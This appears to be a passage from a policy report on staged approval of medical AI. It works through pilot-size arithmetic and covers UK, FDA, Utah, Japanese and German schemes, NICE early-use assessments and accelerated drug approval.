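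Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, gets a different answer by changing the assumption about learning. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* describes the precautionary argument as "turned on its head". In Gans's two-period model, harm can be discovered only through use, and the chance of discovering it in the first period equals the share of possible use that the regulator allows. If the regulator can withdraw the technology, it should permit either full use or none. Full use can be right even when the regulator expects the first period to do more harm than good, because the knowledge gained improves the decision about the second. If nobody can withdraw the technology, partial use can be best.

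Gans is concerned with harms such as misinformation and disruption to education, which are very hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Medical tools can be tested only partly before use. A hospital can measure how often a sepsis score is right by running the software without alerting staff and comparing its output with what happens to patients, but it cannot learn that way whether nurses begin to ignore the alarms. Gans does not favour wide release for everything. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he called for small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit them.

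### Leaving it to professionals and the courts

Some regulators would rather issue guidance on AI than regulate it. For *Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Pharmacy Practice*, researchers interviewed pharmacy regulators in Canada and the United States, who all agreed that regulating AI was neither viable nor appropriate. They wanted pharmacists to decide, with guidance, how to use AI in their own work. A pharmacist knows the patient and can ignore a bad suggestion, and a professional body can revise guidance faster than a legislature can amend a law. The researchers warned that under this approach practice would fragment, blame would shift to individual pharmacists, and nobody might be left regulating the technology.

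Liability is meant to deter careless use without requiring prior permission. Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compare it with authorisation before sale and withdrawal afterwards. They recommend liability for activities that bring small benefits to people outside the transaction, because it discourages companies from experimenting too much. When those benefits are large, they recommend shielding companies from liability so that fear of lawsuits does not suppress useful work.

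English negligence law judges a doctor largely by whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did, provided that opinion withstands logical scrutiny. There may be no settled opinion on a new AI tool. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that a tool's better average accuracy is not enough to oblige doctors to use it. It proposes that endorsement by medical institutions and minimum standards of transparency should guide when doctors may or must use it.

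Courts also struggle with harm that shows up only in statistics. Suppose a tool raises the number of deaths among 5,000 patients from 100 to 110. Each bereaved family can show only a one in eleven chance that the tool caused the death, but a civil court normally requires proof that it more likely than not did. All 110 families could therefore lose their cases, even though the tool caused ten of the deaths.

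### A worked example

Suppose a new tool has a 60% chance of preventing 10 deaths per 10,000 patients and a 40% chance of causing 20. Hospitals would use it on 100,000 patients a year, so it would either prevent 100 deaths a year or cause 200.

If the regulator releases the tool fully for two years, the expected result is a net loss of 40 lives (2 × (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200) = −40), even though the tool is more likely to help than to harm. Refusing the tool saves no lives and loses none. If the regulator instead limits the tool to 5,000 patients in the first year and permits full use in the second only if it proves good, the first year loses one life on average (0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1) and the second saves 60 (0.6 × 100 = 60), for an expected net gain of 59 lives.

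That figure assumes that the regulator can tell after the first year whether the tool is good or bad. If 2% of these patients die without the tool, there would be about 100 deaths among 5,000 patients, compared with 95 with a good tool and 110 with a bad one. Chance alone typically moves the count by about 10 (the square root of 5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98). If 103 patients died, the probability that the tool is good would fall only from 60% to about 58%.

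The regulator can still use a noisy result. A bad tool does twice as much harm as a good one does good, so wider release makes sense only if the tool is at least two-thirds likely to be good. In this example, the tool meets that threshold if 100 or fewer patients die. A good tool would pass this test about 72% of the time and a bad one about 18%, and the expected saving falls from 59 lives to 28. It falls further, to about 18, if the regulator doesn't know the usual death rate and has to estimate it from another 5,000 patients treated without the tool.

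A larger first year gives a clearer answer but exposes more people to a tool that may be bad. The table applies the same two-thirds rule to first years of different sizes, again assuming that the regulator knows the usual death rate. In the last column, the sites that start in the first year cannot stop in the second.

| Patients in first year | Expected deaths, good / bad tool | Chance that a good tool passes | Chance that a bad tool passes | Lives saved over two years if use can stop | Lives saved if the first sites cannot stop |
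|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 95 / 110 | 72% | 18% | 28 | 25 |
| 20,000 | 380 / 440 | 92% | 6% | 47 | 33 |
| 35,000 | 665 / 770 | 97% | 2% | 50 | 23 |
| 100,000 | 1,900 / 2,200 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 40 | −40 |

When a regulator can withdraw a tool, full release with good monitoring does better than either refusal or a small pilot, which supports part of Gans's argument. Limiting the first year to about 35,000 patients does better still, because by then the death count is enough to tell a good tool from a bad one, and further patients add risk but little knowledge. Gans, however, assumes that each additional patient adds equally to the chance of noticing harm. On that assumption, a pilot of 5,000 would expose a bad tool only one time in twenty, so a year without detected harm would be too weak a reason to expand. The pilot would result in one lost life and achieve nothing, while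 full release followed by withdrawal would still save 40 lives. The choice between a pilot and wide monitored use therefore depends on how quickly evidence accumulates with use, which varies by type of harm.

### When limited release is worthwhile

Let *p* be the probability that the tool is good, *G* the lives a good tool saves in a year of full use, *L* the lives a bad one costs, and *s* the share of patients in the first year. Let *a* and *b* be the chances that a good and a bad tool pass the test for wider release. If use can stop, the expected number of lives saved over two years is

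*V* = *s*[*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*] + *apG* − *b*(1 − *p*)*L*

For the pilot of 5,000, this comes to −1 + 60*a* − 80*b*. If the results don't help distinguish good tools from bad ones, both pass equally often, so *a* equals *b* and the total is negative however strict the test is. Limited release is worthwhile only if the evidence makes *a* sufficiently larger than *b*.

How far apart the two possibilities lie, measured in units of chance variation, is roughly

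Δ√(*n*/*r*)

where *n* is the number of patients, *r* the usual death rate and Δ the difference in death rates between a bad tool and a good one. In the example this is 0.003 × √(5,000/0.02) = 1.5, and doubling it takes four times as many patients. A different setting can help as much as a bigger pilot. Where only 2 patients in 1,000 usually die, the same 5,000 would see about 5 deaths with a good tool and 20 with a bad one, which few regulators would confuse. Investigators can also count more frequent events, such as wrong doses, provided those events really do predict deaths.

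The regulator must also be able to withdraw the tool. A first year of full release saves 40 lives on average if the tool can be withdrawn and leads to 40 more deaths on average if it cannot, while the pilot of 5,000 loses only about three lives' worth of benefit. Some AI products are hard to withdraw for technical reasons. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

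Health economists have a similar test for new treatments. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* distinguishes "approval with research", where patients receive the treatment while studies continue, from "only in research", where the decision on approval waits for the results. Waiting may be the only option when adoption is costly to reverse or when approval would make further data harder to collect. For instance, a hospital that can buy a tool has less reason to join a trial in which half its patients go without it.

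*Decision uncertainty and value of further research* works through these questions for an operation that repairs complex aneurysms of the abdominal aorta. Surgeons cannot undo the operation, and no randomised trial had tested it. But few patients need it, so removing all uncertainty would be worth only about £11 million to the UK, too little to justify a large, long trial. Most of the uncertainty was about deaths from the operation itself, which a short trial or a well-designed observational study could measure. The analysis suggested offering the operation only as part of research.

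Finally, the regulator must be willing to stop use of the tool after a bad result. Suppose it does so only with probability *w* and otherwise allows full use. Even if the pilot of 5,000 identified a bad tool without error, it would save an expected 80*w* − 21 lives compared with refusal, so *w* would have to exceed about 26% for the pilot to do better than refusal. If the regulator relies on the noisy death count, *w* must exceed 43%. If it instead allows a first year of full release, *w* must exceed 50%.

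An advantage of the speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose is that a regulator that cares only about society's welfare never has a reason to abandon it later. Real agencies also have to deal with companies and patients who have come to rely on a product, and regulators have sometimes left products on the market after the promised evidence failed to appear. The power to reopen every decision is also not always desirable. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities that are costly to undo and whose harm becomes known only once they are under way. It identifies conditions in which a regulator should commit not to review its decision later.

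For a pilot, the regulator instead has to commit in advance to stopping. Before the first patient is enrolled, it can set the limit of 100 deaths and make the permission expire after a year, so that use of the tool stops if the regulator does nothing.

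## How does staged approval of medical AI work?

Staged approval requires decisions at each stage about who may use the product, what it may do, what evidence the developer must collect and who decides whether use can expand. In October 2026 the British government accepted a proposal for such a scheme, and the US state of Utah began running one for acne prescriptions. The FDA was taking comments on a similar idea. Japan has had a two-step approval for medical software since 2023.

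### Learner plates for new models

The British proposal came from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory body that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up in September 2025. On 10 September 2026 the Commission published 44 recommendations, including that the MHRA introduce staged authorisations for new AI models. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) likens these to the L-plates that learner drivers in Britain must display. The health service would first use a new model under close supervision and tight restrictions. The MHRA would grant a fuller authorisation only after the model had proved safe and effective in practice.

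The first users would be hospitals and other providers that can show they are ready for AI, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. They would work with the developer, apply extra risk controls and gather evidence towards full authorisation. The Commission wants the UK's health departments to develop a toolbox to help providers judge whether they are ready for a particular product. Contracts would record which risk controls the developer and the provider had each promised, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities".

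In Britain, an experienced driver must supervise a learner until an independent examiner passes the learner against a published standard. Hospitals can supervise AI in the same way fairly easily, but an equivalent test is harder to create. An examiner can judge a driver in 40 minutes because someone who copes with ordinary traffic for that long will probably cope with most other traffic. A language model that answers one set of questions well may still fail on others, so the MHRA would have to rely mainly on the record of supervised use. The scheme therefore depends on how many patients that record must cover and how many errors would fail a product, but the MHRA's announcement gives neither figure.

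The choice of hospitals also affects how well a tool's record predicts its performance elsewhere. A hospital that passes a readiness check probably has staff who question odd outputs and engineers who notice when a data feed breaks. The same tool may do worse in a hospital without them. Performance also varies between sites for other reasons, as it did with Epic's revised sepsis model. The MHRA would need evidence from supervised use in ordinary hospitals before it could treat a good record as typical.

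### What the government has agreed to

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, but on staged authorisation it promised only to explore new pathways, according to MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). Other commitments have dates. By December 2026 the MHRA is to publish draft guidance on how developers should manage changes to AI devices. In 2027 it will begin consulting on which AI products count as medical devices and which risk class each belongs in. A roadmap with timelines and responsibilities for every recommendation is due by spring 2027. The government has also funded AI Airlock, the MHRA's regulatory sandbox, for three more years. Its next phase will test ways of monitoring devices in use.

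The MHRA can do some of this through guidance, without waiting for Parliament. For example, it can tell developers how it will treat a software update. But the Commission wants an updated definition of a medical device, a new classification system and fines for developers that break the rules, and these need new law. Ministers would have to put new regulations before Parliament to amend the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which contain the current definition and classes.

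The order of these reforms matters because developers of class I products, which need no outside review, gain nothing by accepting a supervised first stage. HTN reports that the Commission thinks some of the many AI products in that class may need more than self-registration. Until the classes change, staged authorisation would mainly attract developers whose products already face outside assessment. It would also exclude software that the law does not treat as a device, such as tools that only transcribe and summarise consultations.

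Supervision also costs money, and the sandbox funding is for a different programme. If a doctor spends three minutes checking each output, 500 cases take 25 hours and 30,000 cases take 1,500 hours, most of a doctor's working year. A hospital that has to pay for that time has less reason to volunteer. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, the charity that did research for the Commission, said the "real test" would be whether the National Health Service (NHS) has the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI safely at the scale needed.

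### How doctors, industry and the public responded

Professional bodies and industry both welcomed the Commission's report. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, said that gaps in the rules had kept AI from fulfilling its potential, and he particularly welcomed the report's support for monitoring devices in use. The Royal College of Pharmacy stressed that AI should support professional judgement and not replace it. ABHI, a trade association for health technology companies, and the BioIndustry Association both asked for predictable routes to market. Newton's Tree, which monitors AI in NHS hospitals and would gain business from a monitoring requirement, said performance can change once a system is in routine use. These statements all come from the MHRA's press release, most of them under the heading "Additional supportive quotes", so they don't show how much opposition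 there was.

The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and found broad public support that depended on strong safety standards, human oversight and openness about when AI is in use. The Health Foundation held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Their top priority was accuracy, and they saw human oversight as a critical condition.

Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that a separate call for evidence drew responses from 761 individuals and organisations, who wanted significant reform but not a complete overhaul. HTN reports that, in findings from the Commission's research that the MHRA published earlier in 2026, 73% of respondents disagreed that the present rules were enough to ensure safety and performance, and 61% thought the requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient. Staged approval asks for less evidence at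 the start, so it addresses the concern about clinical evidence only if the later stages produce what is missing. Even a supervised first stage would come too early for National Nurses United, the American union that wants proof before any use.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI outlines a possible way to sort them by risk, based on both the activity the device performs and the consequence of an error. A tool that chooses a drug would rank higher on activity than one that summarises a patient's record, because it takes on more of the doctor's work. But a summary that omits a severe allergy can kill, while a poor choice between two mild skin creams may do little harm. A regulator that looked only at activity would examine the skin-cream tool closely and might allow the summary tool with little scrutiny.

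The paper then describes a "competency assessment", which the FDA based loosely on how doctors train and qualify. The developer would first run the device through benchmarks, which are standard tests outside the clinic. Clinical confirmation would follow, to check that the device performs as intended. Both steps would come before the device became generally available to patients, whereas the British proposal would gather more of the evidence during supervised use. The agency also lists several ways to monitor devices after sale, with closer monitoring for riskier products.

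The FDA has asked whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. By the rule of three, a developer that tests 3,000 independent cases and finds no harmful errors can conclude with 95% confidence that the harmful error rate is below about 0.1%. If it tests only 300 and finds none, the bound is about 1%, and the other 2,700 cases take place in ordinary care. If the true rate were 1%, about 27 of those patients would experience a harmful error before the evidence matched what the longer test would have provided. The exchange makes sense if the benefit to patients of having the device earlier outweighs that harm, or if someone checks the device's outputs before they can do harm.

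The paper sets no policy, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal powers for such an exchange. The agency can attach conditions, including further studies, when it grants premarket approval to a high-risk device. But nearly all AI devices go through 510(k), and a 510(k) clearance does not expire. A developer that failed to deliver its monitoring data would normally keep its permission unless the agency took separate action. In an earlier pilot, begun in 2017 with nine software companies, the FDA tested a scheme that would have shortened review for developers with a good record and relied more on data collected once products were in use. It concluded in 2022 that the approach would need a change in the law.

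The agency took comments from manufacturers, clinicians, researchers and the public until 19 October 2026. In its announcement, it describes the paper as both the start of a process that puts patient safety first and part of the Trump administration's effort to bring AI products to market faster. Those aims conflict over how much testing can wait until after products go on sale.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

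Utah has gone further than either national regulator. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The company says this is the first in the United States. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

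Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Oversight loosens as the number of patients grows. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterward. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

On the FDA's two axes, this product would rank high for activity, because it takes over a decision that the law normally reserves for clinicians, and fairly low for consequence. Much of the protection comes from the short list of drugs, which excludes isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. A mistake about whether a patient is pregnant is therefore less dangerous than it would be with the full range of acne drugs. This limit protects patients from the first day, even if no one has measured the error rate.

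A state can decide who may prescribe within its borders, because states regulate the practice of medicine. But the FDA regulates medical devices, so this kind of software may also need federal clearance, even if Utah permits it.

### What 100 and 500 clean cases would show

If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the rate of wrong prescriptions is below about 3% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. After 500 prescriptions without an error, the bound falls to 0.6%. The table shows how often tools of different quality would get through the first 100 and the first 500 prescriptions without an error. Its last column gives the expected number of wrong prescriptions among patients 101 to 500, whose prescriptions no physician checks in advance.

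| True rate of wrong prescriptions | Chance of none in the first 100 | Chance of none in the first 500 | Expected among patients 101 to 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | almost 0% | 20 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 4 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 0.4 |

A very bad tool will make errors in the first 100 cases. A tool that is wrong once in 100 prescriptions has better than a one in three chance of getting through them without an error, but it will almost certainly make one before the 500th. A tool that is wrong once in 1,000 will usually get through all 500 without an error. If it then treated 100,000 people, about 100 would get a wrong prescription, and the pilot would probably have shown no sign of the problem. That risk may be acceptable for a mild skin cream, but few regulators would accept it for a blood thinner.

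A regulator also needs a rule for what happens when the physician rejects a prescription, because otherwise oversight loosens after the 100th patient however badly the tool performs. One rejection in the first 100 raises the upper bound on the tool's error rate from 3% to about 4.7%, and two raise it to about 6.2%. But a rule that demands a perfect record would hold back many good tools, since one in ten of those with an error rate of only 0.1% would fail.

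If the physician catches only half the errors, the bounds double to 6% and 1.2%. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a person can remain nominally responsible for a decision the system has in practice already made. A physician who reviews a prescription on the day it is written can judge whether it was reasonable, but not whether it worked, because acne treatments take weeks to show an effect. Five hundred clean reviews would mean that physicians agreed with the AI, but someone would have to contact the patients later to learn whether they got better.

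A good overall record may also hide a problem in a smaller group. If 50 of the 500 patients have dark skin, on which inflammation can look different, a record with no errors rules out only error rates above about 6% for them. The same problem arises with a tool that handles many drugs. If 500 cases were spread evenly over 200 drugs, each drug would have only two or three. A regulator that wanted 500 error-free cases for every drug would need 100,000. It could group similar drugs, but only where it had reason to think the AI would make the same kinds of mistake with each.

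The weekly samples, by contrast, are meant to catch a tool that has got worse. Suppose the physician checks one prescription in 20, chosen at random. Each wrong prescription then has a one in 20 chance of being checked, so on average the AI will have issued about 20 of them by the time the physician sees one. That number is the same whether errors are common or rare, although it takes longer to reach when they are rare. Checking one prescription in five would reduce it to about five.

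### How fast to widen use

The same arithmetic can help a regulator decide how large each stage should be. After *n* clean cases, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If the next stage adds *m* patients and nobody checks the outputs in advance, the number of errors to expect at that rate is

3*m*/*n*

Nolla's second stage adds 400 patients after the tool has treated 100 without error, so the figure is 12. If each stage added only as many patients as the tool had already treated without error, the figure would always be three.

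This caution takes time. A tool needs 30,000 error-free cases to support a bound of one error in 10,000. Starting from 100 cases, it gets there in nine stages if the total doubles each time, or in four if the total grows fivefold, as it does between Nolla's 100th and 500th patients. If each stage takes two months to produce results, the first plan lasts 18 months and the second eight. The developer may well want to replace the underlying model during that time. The regulator would then have to decide whether the new version stays at the current stage or returns to an earlier one, so the MHRA's guidance on changes is as important to a staged scheme as the stages themselves.

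A regulator can use larger steps where errors are mild or easy to reverse. It can also keep the advance check for longer. The errors that the physician catches then never reach a patient, but the tool saves less of the physician's time.

### Japan's two-step approval

Under the two-step approval that Japan's health ministry set out in 2023, a developer can first win approval for a limited claim about its software, based on limited evidence, and start selling it. The developer then collects clinical data from use and applies again for a fuller claim. For example, software might estimate the stiffness of a patient's arteries from a signal recorded at the wrist. The first approval might cover only the estimate, based on tests showing that it matches a laboratory instrument. The developer might then seek the second approval to claim that doctors who act on the estimate prevent strokes, which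 only a study of patients over time can support.

This arrangement keeps the official claim in line with the evidence, but it has less control over what doctors do. Few doctors would measure arterial stiffness except to decide on treatment, so a doctor who buys the software after the first step may use it for the purpose that the second step is meant to test. A British or Utah-style limit on who may use a product, and on how many patients, would be harder to get round in this way.

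Japan also changed its payment rules to suit the scheme. Its public insurance does not normally let hospitals combine insured treatment with extras that the patient buys. Since 2024, however, hospitals have been able to charge patients for software that has passed only the first step of approval, while insurance covers the rest of their care. This gives developers some income while they collect data, but patients may pay for a product whose benefit nobody has yet confirmed.

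### The patients who go first

Staged approval exposes the first patients to a product when the least is known about it, and much of the benefit goes to later patients. Defenders can reply that somebody has to be first under any system, and that early patients may gain from a good tool sooner and are supervised more closely than later ones. The first participants in clinical trials also face risk, but they have usually consented, an ethics committee has reviewed the plan, and the sponsor has often promised compensation. A hospital that uses a provisionally authorised tool in ordinary care may provide none of these safeguards.

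Whether the first stage needs ethics approval may depend on whether it counts as research. The patients are receiving ordinary treatment, but the developer is also using them to gather evidence for a regulator. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, asked the Commission for greater clarity about when AI-related activities constitute research (HRA, 2026). Allen and colleagues, whose scheme sorts hospital tools by risk, would require ethics approval for the riskier ones whether or not their use is called research.

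Consent is simple for a product like Nolla's, since a patient who does not want an AI prescription can see a doctor. It is harder for software that sets the order in which radiologists read scans, because one patient's place in the queue depends on everyone else's. A hospital could leave the scans of patients who object in the ordinary queue, but those patients might then wait longer. Letting patients refuse can also weaken the evidence. If older patients refuse more often, the regulator will learn less about how the tool works for them.

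Telling patients about AI is less demanding for a hospital than getting their consent. Patients told the Commission that they want to know when AI is used in their care, and it recommends a new expectation that they will be informed. It also wants the public to be able to look up safety information about particular AI devices, including adverse incidents. For a product in its first stage, a notice that the clinic uses AI would omit the most important fact, that the tool has only provisional permission. The equivalent of a learner driver's L-plate would be a notice that states this, along with the number of people the tool has treated so far and the errors found.

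The Commission recommends that the Department of Health and Social Care bring healthcare organisations together to ensure that patients can obtain redress if their care "falls below what is reasonably expected", according to HTN. The government has made a similar promise. Both wordings tie redress to substandard care. But a patient could suffer a serious reaction even if the hospital supervised a first-stage tool exactly as agreed and a competent doctor approved its prescription, because of an interaction that neither the tool nor the doctor could reasonably have predicted. Since nobody fell below the expected standard, the patient may get nothing, despite having helped to produce the evidence on which later patients will rely.

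Companies that sponsor drug trials in Britain commonly promise to compensate injured participants without requiring them to prove fault. A regulator could make a similar promise a condition of first-stage permission, just as British law requires learner drivers to have insurance before they drive on the road. Small developers might struggle to insure a product with almost no track record. The regulator could then lower the cap on patient numbers to limit possible claims, or the state could share the cost, since the health service also benefits from what it learns from treating the first patients.

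## What happens when developers must produce the missing evidence by a deadline?

An *evidence deadline* is a date by which a developer must deliver evidence that was missing at approval. Staged authorisations limit how widely hospitals use a product in the meantime, but without a deadline the evidence can stay missing for years. German public insurers pay for some health apps with evidence deadlines, and the NHS uses AI tools for skin cancer and radiotherapy on the same terms. The longest record comes from the United States, where drugs have been able to get early approval in return for later trials since 1992. Most developers in these schemes eventually produce evidence, but often late, and regulators have struggled to remove products when developers never produce it.

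### How a deadline is built

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, is software that judges from images whether a skin lesion may be cancer. It can work alone or with a health professional checking its results. It has a European certificate in class III, the highest risk class, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. In May 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments are effective and worth their cost, said that hospitals could use DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence.

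NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging* (2025) lists two questions that must be answered before NICE can recommend routine use. The first is how DERM changes the number of appointments and biopsies, and the time to diagnosis, compared with dermatologists working from images without AI. The second is how accurate DERM is on black or brown skin. The company can compare hospitals that use DERM with hospitals that don't, adjusting for differences between their patients, or it can measure the same hospital before and after installation. NICE checks after six months that agreements to collect the data are in place, and checks every year that the work is on course. After three years the company submits its results and NICE decides whether to recommend routine use.

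The plan also needs to specify what happens if the deadline passes without the evidence. In the 2025 version, NICE "will withdraw" its recommendation if the company does not meet the monitoring conditions. In the current version it "may" do so, and the company can ask for an extension. In March 2026 NICE also downgraded a third question from essential to helpful. That question was how DERM's accuracy compares with that of dermatologists working from images. NICE already had good indirect evidence on this, so the change may be sensible, but a developer that sees some terms relaxed in the first year has less reason to treat the rest as fixed.

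Three years may be too short to answer the question about skin colour. By the rule of three, showing that DERM misses fewer than 5% of cancers on black or brown skin requires about 60 cancers with none missed. Suppose one in 100 of these referrals is cancer and the participating hospitals see 1,000 such patients a year. Collecting 60 cancers would then take six years. Until the evidence arrives, NICE wants a health professional to check every lesion on black or brown skin, which protects these patients but means they benefit less from any time the software saves.

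The company also depends on hospitals for its data. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* tells hospitals that only the company has a duty to generate evidence and that they need not take part. A hospital can therefore use the tool for three years without contributing evidence to the decision about it.

NICE sets how long the company has to produce the evidence and leaves it to arrange the studies. For drugs in the United States, the company usually proposes the dates, and the FDA agrees to and enforces them. A developer knows better than a regulator how quickly hospitals can recruit patients, and it can hardly complain later that its own date was impossible. But it also benefits from a later date, so the regulator needs independent estimates of recruitment. Deadlines are least effective when nobody outside the company can enforce them, which is a weakness of some frontier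 AI developers' plans for future safety methods.

### Germany's provisional listing

Since 2020 German doctors have been able to prescribe health apps, and public insurers must pay for any app on an official list. These apps treat or monitor conditions such as depression, back pain and obesity, and not all of them use AI. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) decides within three months whether to list an app. According to BIO-PRO's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung (DiGAV)* (2026), a developer that cannot yet prove a benefit can submit a plan for proving one, and BfArM can then list the app on trial for up to 12 months. An extension can bring the total to 24 months. Apps in the higher-risk class IIb must prove their benefit before they are listed.

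GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of public health insurers, counted 74 apps that had joined the list by the end of 2025. Only 14 had shown a benefit from the start. Of the 60 listed on trial, 34 were later listed permanently, 16 lost their place and 10 were still on trial. So about two-thirds of the 50 completed trials ended in permanent listing, although one in five of those 34 apps had its scope narrowed. BfArM removed seven apps in 2025, more than in any earlier year, and six of them had been on trial for over 12 months.

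The deadline seems to have produced good studies. According to Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung's *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026), an industry publication, all developers of permanently listed apps submitted randomised trials. Few American AI devices have a randomised trial on public record. An app that teaches breathing exercises is easier to test in a randomised trial than software built into a scanner, but German developers also had a much stronger reason to run a trial, because they would otherwise lose their income from public insurance.

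These results come from a selected group. More than 200 developers had applied by the time the German health ministry drafted new rules for the scheme, but only 56 apps were on the list in December 2024. A scheme that admitted nearly every applicant would probably see more failures.

During the first year, the developer sets its own price. Prices have ranged from €119 to €2,077.40, and for the 40 apps that now have a negotiated or arbitrated price, the average fell from €552 to €227. The new price applies from the thirteenth month, but insurers and the developer can only negotiate it once the trial is over. Until they do, insurers keep paying the developer's price, and they reclaim the difference afterwards. If an app fails, the developer keeps the first year's money but must repay everything it received after that. Insurers have spent nearly €8 million on the first year of apps that BfArM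 later removed.

Some trials have also run past the legal maximum. The most expensive app, at €2,077.40, was on trial for 29 months. BfArM removed sinCephalea, an app meant to prevent migraine, after 24 months because it was not convinced of any benefit. The developer went to court, and an emergency order put the app back on the list, so insurers had to keep paying €690 for it. The company entered insolvency proceedings in February 2025. A higher court's decision ended the listing on 22 January 2026, more than three years after it began. The insurers expect to lose most of the refund, which could exceed €10 million.

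GKV-Spitzenverband wants to abolish trial listing and apply negotiated prices from the first day. Its members are the insurers that pay for the products, so it has an interest in a stricter scheme, but its figures on overruns are hard to dismiss. BVMed, an association of device makers, calls the insurers' conclusions one-sided and suggests that some requirements are unclear or very demanding. The government has not adopted the insurers' proposal, and in June 2026 it issued rules for trial listing of digital nursing-care products (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). Applicants must at least show, by analysing data from the product's use, that a benefit is plausible.

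### NICE's early-use recommendations

NICE began its scheme in 2022 as early value assessment and now calls it early-use assessment. Products must already have the regulatory approval they need for use in the UK. An outside research group reviews the evidence in about nine weeks, and a committee then recommends a product for use while further evidence is collected, limits it to research, or rejects it. Harmala, Unwin and colleagues report in *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies* that NICE had used this route for 28 of its 33 evaluations of digital products by November 2026. In 15 of the 27 completed evaluations, the essential missing evidence included data on whether the products work compared with usual care or over a long enough period.

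Time limits vary. NICE's draft guidance proposed four years of evidence gathering for five tools that help doctors spot growths during a colonoscopy: CAD EYE, ENDO-AID, EndoScreener, GI Genius and MAGENTIQ-COLO, according to Digital Health's *NICE recommends AI tools that spot bowel cancer warnings earlier*. In October 2026 it proposed two years for five tools that help radiologists find prostate cancer on MRI scans, as National Health Executive's *NICE backs AI prostate cancer detection tools for NHS use* reported. Prabhakar Rajan, a professor of urology quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*, said researchers still had to find out whether the tools reduce unnecessary biopsies and perform equally well in different groups of patients. Two years may be enough to count biopsies, but it is too short to learn whether men live longer,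 because prostate cancer usually develops slowly.

NICE doesn't give every developer a deadline. It found too little evidence to let hospitals use AI for reading chest X-rays in suspected lung cancer, and its *Information for the public* lists ChestLink, Annalise CXR and other products that should be used only in research. *Learning While Using*, by Wong and McArthur, examines 12 early-use assessments published between June 2025 and June 2026, in which NICE recommended 41 of the 89 products for use while more evidence is gathered. Only the assessment of AI that helps to read heart ultrasound scans made no positive recommendations.

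It is still largely unknown whether developers will deliver the evidence. When Lovell, Barnish and colleagues reviewed the scheme in *NICE’s early value assessment* (2025), 17 evidence plans were available but no developer had completed one. They expected NICE to reassess the first products in 2026. One early test case is AI that outlines tumours and healthy organs on scans before radiotherapy, which NICE recommended in September 2023 in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning*. NICE wanted to know whether the tools change the radiation dose that reaches healthy organs, and how much time they save once staff have corrected the outlines. The developers had three years to answer, until around September 2026. A list of NICE's planned work from June 2026 did not include a new assessment of these tools, but the evidence was not yet due and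 NICE may have added one since.

Lovell and colleagues, who work for one of the groups that carry out these reviews, doubt that the plans are strong enough. NICE has set no quality standards for the data, and a developer that collects poor data faces no clear consequence except a greater risk of rejection at the end. They fear that developers will fail to supply the data they agreed to collect, as companies often did with medicines in England. Public funding is also limited, and the only round so far has supported just seven research projects.

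### Accelerated approval of drugs

The United States has used a similar arrangement for drugs for more than 30 years. Under *accelerated approval*, the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness on evidence that it improves a substitute measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the benefit is real.

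Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (JAMA, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs to which the FDA had given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, 10 had been withdrawn, and seven were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46. The FDA had therefore converted some approvals without proof that patients lived longer or better, often because the drug delayed the cancer's growth. When a developer meets its deadline with another substitute measure, regulators still don't know whether the drug helps patients live longer or better. The same could happen with AI if a company that owes evidence about patients' health delivers a larger study of accuracy instead.

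Many trials are also late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 accelerated approvals had incomplete confirmatory trials, 35 of which were past their original completion date. Medicare and Medicaid, two public insurance programmes, had spent more than $18 billion over four years on drugs whose trials were overdue.

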